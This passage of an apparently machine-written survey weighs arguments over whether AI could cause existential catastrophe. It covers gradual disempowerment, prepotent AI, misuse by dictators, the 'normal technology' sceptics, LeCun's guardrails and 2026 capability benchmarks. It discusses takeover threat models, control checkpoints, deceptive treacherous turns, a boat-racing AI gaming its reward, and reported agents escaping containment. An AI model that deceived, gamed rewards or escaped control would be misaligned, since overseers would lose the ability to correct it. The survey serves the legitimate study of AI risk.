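4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and rival American and Chinese blocs have split the world economy.
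5. An AI-driven cyberattack on power grids causes blackouts across three continents.
6. Financial markets crash and riots break out. Distrust makes it harder to restore order, while AI failures disrupt hospitals and communications.
7. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may collapse for good.

The AI in this scenario is quite capable, since it maintains and improves itself well enough that few new jobs appear. But no single system has to match people at everything or plan a takeover.

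Kasirzadeh contrasts the accumulative view with a passage in *The Precipice* where Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that are bad in total. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Ord describes the moment when humanity loses its potential, while Kasirzadeh describes what leads up to it. In the 2040 scenario, that moment might come during the blackouts or the wars, after years of decline. Kasirzadeh also notes that Ord calls climate change a gradual process.

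The distinction matters more for prevention, because a government that watched only for a dangerous superintelligence could miss the slow build-up of other harms. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central oversight of advanced AI, together with a network of bodies that monitor its effects on different parts of society and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system.

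### Gradual disempowerment

Ord's wording fits less well if humanity loses control too slowly for anyone to identify a decisive moment. Bostrom allowed for this in 2002, when he described a slow erosion of humanity's potential or core values as a "whimper". *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how AI could cause such an outcome without any AI plotting against people.

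Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. They think voting and consumer choice are part of the answer, but that it matters at least as much that these institutions have always needed people to do the work. If AI did the work instead, much of the pressure to look after people would disappear.

In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. If AI replaced workers, companies might increasingly serve AI-run businesses instead. Those businesses could also outbid people for land and energy until many people could no longer afford necessities.

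Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that ruined the communities adopting it tended to die out with them. If AIs produced and passed on most ideas, a harmful ideology could keep spreading without human followers.

States have depended on their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and used AI for policing could become even less responsive.

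People might notice all this and still fail to stop it. A company that kept humans in charge could lose business to one that did not, and a country that held back could fall behind its rivals. Protecting people in one area might weaken them in another. For example, if a government paid everyone who lost a job to AI, citizens would depend on the government for money, and it would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AIs would not be enough, because all this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

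Under "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than today but have little say in what happens. Under "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet their basic needs, or are fed and housed by a system they don't understand or influence, like cattle on an industrial farm.

#### Whether this requires human-level AI

The word "incremental" in the subtitle of "Gradual Disempowerment" refers only to how AI improves. Kulveit and colleagues discuss AI that can eventually compete with or outperform people across nearly all cognitive work, which is roughly human-level AI. If people remained much better at some valuable jobs, they could still earn money, go on strike and refuse orders.

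Other writers openly assume human-level AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) places gradual disempowerment after the arrival of AGI. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. In its full form, then, gradual disempowerment belongs with the view that human-level AI would be enough. It requires AI at that level, but not superintelligence, a conspiracy or a sudden leap in ability.

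Weaker AI could still begin the process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs alone. If those teams were more efficient but their work reflected human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people were still doing part of it. Oil-rich governments show that a state can become less answerable to its citizens even without AI. But these governments still need human soldiers and officials, so their citizens have lost only part of their influence and might regain it.

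#### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues show societies sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Each change in these scenarios makes the next one worse. But people who lose their jobs or rights may organise to reverse the changes. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI during their 2023 strike. Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI.

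This makes a smooth, worldwide loss of human power less likely. But Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effects often didn't last, and strikes work only while employers need the strikers. Resistance would therefore work best before AI could replace most workers. It could also turn into violent conflict, and Jedlička thinks the worst disruption might come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI.

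Another objection is that people can delegate work without losing control of the result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about even without directly controlling AI. A patient, for instance, can choose the surgeon and refuse the operation without directing the surgeon's hands. The comparison holds only while people can judge the results and still have a real alternative, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would gradually lose both.

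### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define dangerous AI by its effects, which avoids the question of what counts as human-level. They call an AI "prepotent" if its deployment would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop it. Such an AI could be very good at a few things and useless at most others. A virus has no intelligence, yet people may be unable to contain it once it spreads, and a narrow AI might conceivably be unstoppable for similarly simple reasons.

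Critch and Krueger worry about prepotent AI that is also misaligned. People might deploy it because they failed to recognise how powerful it was or that it was misaligned. They might also release it unintentionally or on purpose.

The definition of prepotent AI rightly emphasizes whether people could stop an AI rather than how closely its mind resembles theirs. But it assumes the victory premise instead of supporting it, since an AI that people could stop would not be prepotent. Critch and Krueger say only that an AI below human level could conceivably cause extinction, and they thought the systems of 2020 were too limited to pose an existential risk.

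### Catastrophe through obedient AI

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that make their own plans and understand how to gain power, but people could supply those abilities instead. The makers of the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, chose its target and planned the attack. A government or terrorist group could likewise direct an AI that excelled at one dangerous task and had no goals beyond obeying.

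Biological weapons are a common example of how AI misuse could cause mass casualties. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) collects mixed evidence on this risk. An early study suggested that chatbots might make dangerous pathogens easier to obtain. Two later studies found no significant difference in workability between attack plans by people who had only the internet and plans by people who also had a chatbot. By 2025, however, Anthropic and OpenAI had reported evidence that newer models could be more useful to attackers.

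To carry out a biological attack, an attacker would need laboratory skills and equipment as well as information. AI below human level could plausibly make a terrible attack more likely by helping with the parts attackers find hardest. Causing extinction would be much more difficult, because the disease would have to reach isolated groups and spread despite every attempt to contain it.

A small group might instead use obedient AI to seize power. Dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that police and soldiers can refuse, or stand aside while others overthrow the regime. AI police and soldiers that always obeyed would remove that check.

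Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define AGI as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive abilities, and argue that whoever controlled it could take power secretly or manipulate people into accepting them as leaders. This scenario does not require misalignment, but it assumes more capable AI than most arguments about human-level AI do.

A group might be able to seize one country with a less capable AI. It would need machines that could replace most of the country's police, soldiers and officials, but not its scientists or novelists. Keeping power forever and everywhere would be harder, because obedient machines would protect a regime against mutiny but not against a stronger neighbour with machines of its own.

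### Whether better alignment makes misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that attempts to prevent misaligned AI could increase the danger of misuse. An aspiring dictator would have little use for an AI that ignores its instructions, but an AI aligned with the dictator would try to carry them out, however terrible they were.

Some methods that companies already use have this problem. Companies commonly train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a chatbot better at explaining almost anything, including how to hurt people, so preventing misuse depends heavily on the harmlessness training. Users keep finding ways around that training, and anyone able to retrain the model can remove it cheaply. The developers of constitutional AI, a method in which an AI provides the feedback used to train a chatbot, acknowledged that the method could also make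 "pernicious systems" easier to train.

Safety researchers also want AI to be "corrigible", meaning that people can correct its goals if they find a mistake. But someone who stole a corrigible AI could give it new goals too. An AI that firmly refused harmful orders might resist the thief, but if its idea of harm was wrong, it might also resist its makers' attempts to correct it.

Alignment could mean serving the interests of everyone an AI could affect, rather than obeying whoever is in charge. An AI aligned in this way would not harm some people on behalf of others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this in principle, so they describe a tradeoff rather than an unavoidable dilemma. But they argue that, in practice, developers or thieves could later use the same alignment techniques to change the AI's goals.

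Alignment may still be worth pursuing despite this tradeoff. Suppose, with invented figures, that better alignment reduced the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 5% but raised the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 8%. If the two could not both happen, the total risk would fall from 22% to 13%. But if the chance of takeover fell from 4% to 1%, the same increase in misuse would raise the total from 6% to 9%. People who think a takeover is unlikely therefore have more reason to worry about the tradeoff.

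Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest several measures that could reduce both dangers, including slowing the race between developers, requiring outside experts to assess AI before release, and making companies liable for harm it causes. It is less clear whether developers should publish their models' weights. Publishing them lets independent researchers study safety, but it also lets criminals remove the safeguards. Secrecy, however, concentrates power in the few companies or governments that hold the weights.

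### Whether humanity would recover

Even a severe disaster may fall far short of an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides a typical route to existential catastrophe into steps: an AI-related hazard causes serious harm, the harm spreads, attempts to stop it fail, civilization suffers a catastrophe, and the survivors are unable to recover. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the others. People live in many different places and conditions, so some would probably survive and adapt even after an unprecedented global disaster.

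Past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points out that Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains almost everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but weak evidence that it would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. But interconnection could slow recovery if no region were left undamaged to help the others.

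Weak AI would probably also stop working in any collapse it caused, because it needs electricity, computer chips and people to repair its machines. Survivors would face hunger and disease, but not an intelligent opponent trying to stop them from rebuilding.

Defenders of the view can reply that there are many routes to disaster, so the total risk can be substantial even if each route is unlikely. Ten independent routes with a 3% chance each would give a total of about 26%. But the routes are not independent, because whatever helped humanity recover from one collapse would probably help it recover from others. If there were a 90% chance that humanity could recover from every one of them, the total could not exceed 10%, however many routes there were.

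The objection about recovery is weaker against a lasting dictatorship or gradual disempowerment, because neither requires a collapse, and the institutions that people would need to change might keep working very efficiently without human involvement. But these pathways also require the most capable AI. The pathways that require the least capable AI depend on something else, such as a virus or a nuclear war, to do permanent damage.

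Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen could accept all of this, because they claim only that existing AI can make an existential catastrophe more likely. Polarised voters and rival governments would also find it harder to agree on limits for more capable AI, so weak AI could increase the danger from superintelligence even if it could never defeat humanity itself.

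## The view that the premises are unjustified

Most sceptics about misaligned AI say that nobody has given good enough reason to accept the premises of the argument for existential risk. They do not claim to have proved that misaligned AI could never end humanity's prospects. Their objections are independent, so refuting one does not answer the others. Some object that "superintelligence" has no clear meaning, and others that people will give AI power only slowly and under supervision. Some doubt that even a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone, and others think engineers can build capable AI that would not try to dominate.

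Sceptics also don't have to show that any premise is false. The argument requires capability, conflict, victory and permanence all at once, so moderate doubts about each are enough to make a catastrophe very unlikely.

### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Anyone who predicts AI far beyond human intelligence seems to assume that intelligence is a quantity. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that nobody has justified this assumption. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as the capacity to do well in the new intelligence tests, which made the scores usable but left open what they measured. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later collected about 70 expert definitions, and no two were quite the same. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, add that a set of tasks is too crude a measure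 of the many forms human intelligence takes.

A related objection is that intelligence may become harder to increase. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, notes that OpenAI went from grade-school mathematics to solving the Navier–Stokes problem in about three years, but warns against extrapolating the trend because learning more gets harder the more one knows. This is a reason to expect progress to slow at some point, but not to expect it to stop near human level.

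The objection that intelligence is not a single quantity is a good one against charts that put mice, Einstein and future AI on one line, but it does little to weaken a scenario that specifies which abilities the AI has. Physical strength is not a single quantity either, since a weightlifter may lose to a climber at pull-ups, but a bulldozer is stronger than both at knocking down a house. The argument for AI risk likewise depends on AI being much better than people at certain things, such as hacking, strategy and weapons research, which Bostrom lists separately as superpowers.

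Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a testable version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think the nature of many tasks limits how much intelligence can help. Election results, for example, depend partly on chance, so beyond a certain point more intelligence would not improve a forecast, and they believe trained people are already close to that point. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple automated tools at forecasting geopolitical events, or trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Existing persuasion tests provide little evidence about the second prediction. One asked people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do anyway.

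If AI clearly beat such teams, the claim about human limits would be wrong. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued that there is no reason to think evolution on the savannah brought human forecasting to its peak. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that human ability depends on training and tools, including AI, so it can keep rising. This is true, but it makes their prediction harder to refute, because better AI also improves the human team. A cleaner test would compare a team of people and AI with the same AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess the human can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

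### Capability and power

The main argument of *AI as Normal Technology* would hold even if AI surpassed people at every test. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world without becoming independent agents. They distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern humans are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate.

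On this account, AI would have to gain capability, turn it into power, and then use that power against people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability may keep rising indefinitely, but they would prefer to keep AI from gaining power. MIRI and others who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could do this with a sufficiently capable AI, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose controlling AI with methods that engineers already use elsewhere. An AI could have access only to the files and machines its task requires. Automatic circuit breakers could stop it when something went wrong, and simpler, more reliable programs could monitor it. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI, partly because badly controlled AI would be bad for business. Among self-driving car companies, for example, Waymo was cautious and became the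 market leader. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that the market has worked less well with social media, whose harms are harder to trace to a particular product.

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends heavily on the idea that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. This assumes that the AI does help them. If the AI that monitors a company's systems is misaligned, the company has less power than it appears to have. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, because it involves classified systems and different pressures. An army that automates its weapons gives AI power directly, and both Karnofsky and Christiano rely on that possibility.

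Narayanan and Kapoor are also unworried by an AI that takes its instructions too literally. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. This is a good answer to the worry about overly literal AI, but Bostrom's treacherous turn concerns an AI that deliberately behaves well in early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an important engineering problem, and expect better AI to help people detect it as well as commit it. Researchers can also inspect the inside of an AI, which they can't do with a human liar, though how much this helps depends on how well they can interpret what they find.

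Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and more measurements settled the question. But a speculative risk in this sense need not be small, and people still have to decide how cautious to be before the research is done.

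### Why adoption might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, because a new method has to pass through several stages before it changes much:

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models | Computing costs, and a tendency to crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Unreliability, and working knowledge that nobody has written down |
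| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | Habits, training and caution |
| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | Reorganising firms and changing laws |

Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. The gains came once owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and trained workers differently. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn by trial and error. The company Epic built a tool for detecting sepsis that used, as one of its inputs, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the disease. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

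Generative AI seemed to spread much faster. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used it, but their use amounted to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

These figures describe AI that people had to learn to use and check. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but argues that this does not show AI is like earlier technologies. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, including managing other AIs. Electric motors could not redesign factories around themselves, and an AI that could do so would remove some of the delay, although construction, permits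 and experiments would still take time.

Slow adoption is also better evidence about jobs than about danger. Thompson (2026) discusses whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. According to Kapoor and Narayanan in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Thompson agrees with them about the labour market but fears that AI will quickly become dangerous in ways its developers do not foresee. They answer that their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and never depended on slow adoption. They acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to change.

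Like that attacker, an escaped AI would not need hospitals or law firms to adopt it before it broke into their computers. AI companies are also unlikely to wait decades to use AI in their own research, which is where the takeover in *AI 2027* begins. The history of electricity therefore gives Narayanan and Kapoor a stronger argument against Christiano's slow stories, in which AI must first spread through the economy, than against a takeover that starts in a laboratory.

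### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, the usual proposals for containing superintelligence could make things worse. They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers, bans on publishing model weights and, at the extreme, MIRI's treaty. They argue that enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive, because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. Nuclear nonproliferation had a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium, but they see no equivalent for AI. They also warn that if only a few companies had powerful models, thousands of products would share the same flaws, and few outsiders could do safety research.

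Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit and absorb harm from any source. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but email filters and security training can protect the people who receive it. Governments could tighten controls on the materials for biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor also want early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and wide access to AI for defenders.

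Most of these measures would be useful whoever is right about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that promoting competition and openly released models is an exception, because it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend it cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. Whether this is wise depends on how much warning there would be. Resilience works when people survive the first disaster and can learn from it, but MIRI argues that they would have only one chance.

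### Their response to the results of 2026

Many people warmed to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in 2025 after GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor told these readers that they had misunderstood it, because it predicted that AI's effects would be slow even if capabilities advanced rapidly. Neither a weak model nor a sudden breakthrough would therefore be evidence about whether the essay was right.

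They have kept to this position. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that simple operating systems are common student projects, and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still accepted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

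In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Even then, he argued, nothing a company achieved in its laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. Another of the pair's 2026 essays, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, makes the same case using software engineering. Although AI is very good at programming and few regulations limit its use there, the pair see enough evidence to reject the idea that mass layoffs will follow once AI passes some threshold of ability.

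Two months after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan founded a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of those effects more than AI's abilities do. They now list the prospects of self-improving AI among the things that most need evidence, and describe alignment as one part of a broad set of defences.

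Some critics think sceptics should have changed their views more. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier, he and even more conservative colleagues would have told people to panic once AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved Millennium Prize problems. All of this has now happened, and Aaronson has no patience with people who respond by naming some new feat that AI has yet to perform.

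The charge does not fit Narayanan and Kapoor well, because they said in advance that feats of this kind would not change their minds. A theory that no capability result can count against still needs some other test, and they have offered several. Rapid adoption of AI for highly consequential tasks, before regulators could react, would count against their theory. They also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better successor.

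### The joint statement with the authors of *AI 2027*

The clearest test comes from *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement published in Asterisk. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it in November 2025 with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the five together after a workshop where some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. The statement uses "strong AGI" to mean AI that learns, adapts, works independently and coordinates at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they can, faster and more cheaply.

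| Subject | Where they agree | Narayanan and Kapoor | *AI 2027* authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is broadly a normal technology | Its effects will spread as those of electricity did | It may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI |
| Strong AGI | If it arrived and came into use within a decade, the world would not be normal | It needs long feedback from the real world, so this is unlikely | More likely than not within a decade |
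| Benchmarks | AI may soon match experts on most existing tests | For at least 50 years, people will still be better at many jobs | Some tests are good evidence that AI will automate AI research |
| Self-improvement | Doing it in secret would be dangerous | A lack of real-world data could hold it back | It could cause an intelligence explosion |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and tests often miss misaligned behaviour | Other controls can manage the effects | Other controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman |

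They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres, that developers should submit to independent audits, and that governments need more expertise. All five thought that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, but that it might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029.

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful, so their position is less absolute than their title suggests. Both camps would treat such AI as extraordinary, and they differ mainly over how soon it could come and whether people could control it. The sceptics here also share the concern about alignment. They say that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none of them enough power to cause a catastrophe.

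All five predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but ten months later OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Both camps seem to have underestimated how soon AI would make discoveries, even allowing that mathematics doesn't depend on the pace of laboratory work as experimental science does. The mistake weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case less, but only because their case rests on what happens after a discovery.

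### Whether a superintelligence could kill everyone

Richards and colleagues, four AI researchers at Google and at universities in Montreal, wrote their essay in *Noema* magazine in response to the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. They assume for the sake of argument that someone builds an AI better than people at almost every cognitive task. They accept that such an AI could conceivably cause extinction, but consider this extremely unlikely.

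Richards and colleagues use biology to dispute the common assumption that a more intelligent species naturally wipes out a less intelligent one. Apart from humans, they know of no species that has done so. Less intelligent species can also cause extinctions. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to destroy three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. One species causes another's extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting it or ruining its environment, and Richards and colleagues argue that AI can do none of these on its own.

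AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply it with electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and protect humans, just as humans have reason to protect the plants that produce their oxygen. To manage without people, it would need fully automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. This would take a long time because robotics advances more slowly than software. Each major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. Giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction would be another checkpoint, and would be a terrible idea even if the AI were not very intelligent. If an AI tried to trick people into building what it needed, training and software could help them resist, as they already do with phishing.

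This is a strong objection to stories in which an AI kills everyone soon after it emerges. It is weaker against stories in which the AI can wait. In *AI 2027*, for example, the AIs wait until robots can replace human workers. A checkpoint helps only if people recognise it and are willing to stop there, and companies and states that feared falling behind might not stop at any checkpoint.

Dependence also protects people less than the comparison with plants suggests. Humans depend on wheat and cattle and preserve both, but cattle have no say in their own future. A superintelligence that needed human labour might likewise keep people alive but permanently disempowered. The Devonian example can even support the case for AI risk, since the plants destroyed those species without hunting them or intending any harm. MIRI similarly fears that waste heat from an AI's industry could harm people as a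 side effect.

Richards and colleagues say the danger would be more credible if companies automated the whole chain from mining to chip-making, or if governments built autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction, because their main reasons for doubting it would then disappear. Nobody has automated the whole chain so far, but theahura reports heavy investment and constant advances in robotics, which weakens the assumption that hardware will always lag far behind.

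### LeCun on the drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, doubts that AI would come into conflict with people. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because humans happen to have both. Humans evolved as social animals that competed for status and mates, and natural selection favored those who won. Engineers don't need to put an AI through the same process. LeCun has often pointed to orangutans, which are clever but largely solitary and show little drive to dominate one another.

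LeCun outlined an alternative design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The AI would use a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then choose the actions with the lowest "cost". Engineers would fix part of that cost permanently, so the AI could not learn to ignore it. In later talks LeCun called such fixed parts guardrails. A kitchen robot, for example, might reject any plan that involved swinging a knife near people.

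The usual reply is that instrumental convergence could lead an AI to seek control even if it has no desire to dominate. An AI can also go wrong when its only goal is to score points in a game. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a boat-racing program that learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. They expect such programs to be useless more often than dangerous in the real world, but LeCun's guardrails would face a similar difficulty. Engineers can hard-code a rule against harming people, but the AI still has to recognise harm, probably using a component trained on examples, which may be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

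LeCun's argument is strongest as a claim about what engineers could build. It shows that an AI can be intelligent without being ambitious, which the orthogonality thesis also implies, but not that companies will choose such a design or that training will produce the AI they intended. The evolutionary explanation would look much weaker if AI systems of many different designs resisted being switched off or gathered resources without being told to. A system built to LeCun's plan that found a way around its guardrails would be telling evidence against them.

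## Has AI reached human level, and will it go further?

By December 2026, AI had outdone the world's best mathematicians on some famous problems but still did worse than ordinary professionals at some work that requires judgement. This makes "human level" hard to apply, since one model can be far above it at one task and well below it at another.

### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch launched the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate the strongest models.

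AI has also solved problems that, unlike benchmark questions, had no known answer. Besides settling the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, in October AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology (GeekRadar, 2026, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*). In both cases a computer checked the main proof line by line. The blogger djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

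AI does less well on a fixed set of problems with a small budget. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AIs 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026, and $300 to spend on each question. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). This low score is hardly a sign of subhuman ability, since no human had solved any of the 68.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, tests how well a system copes with something new, without the centuries of earlier work that mathematicians can draw on. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal themselves. People can solve all of them. When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still gives only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 in May. According to ARC Prize's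 *Results*, Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November.

The 100% score comes from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, in which the AI keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz gives November's scores in the standard setup as 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. The adapted setup seems a fair comparison with people, since human players also remember their reasoning, but the standard one is better for comparing models from different companies.

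ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares how many moves the AI and people needed. About 500 members of the public had played the games. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep separating humans from AI.

### METR's time horizon

It is hard to tell from such scores how much work an AI could do by itself. The best-known attempt to measure this is the "time horizon", developed by the evaluation group METR. The group pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve showing how their success rate falls as the tasks take humans longer. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts that an agent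 will succeed half the time.

People often misread this number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

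| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), who introduced the measure with colleagues at METR, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest results in November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the new value at about a work week, or forty hours, with a doubling every 3.6 months. At the earlier pace, the horizon would have grown from 50 minutes to about five hours by September 2026.

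The recent values are much less certain than the early ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. One reason is that long tasks are expensive to time. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The November suite contains longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates.

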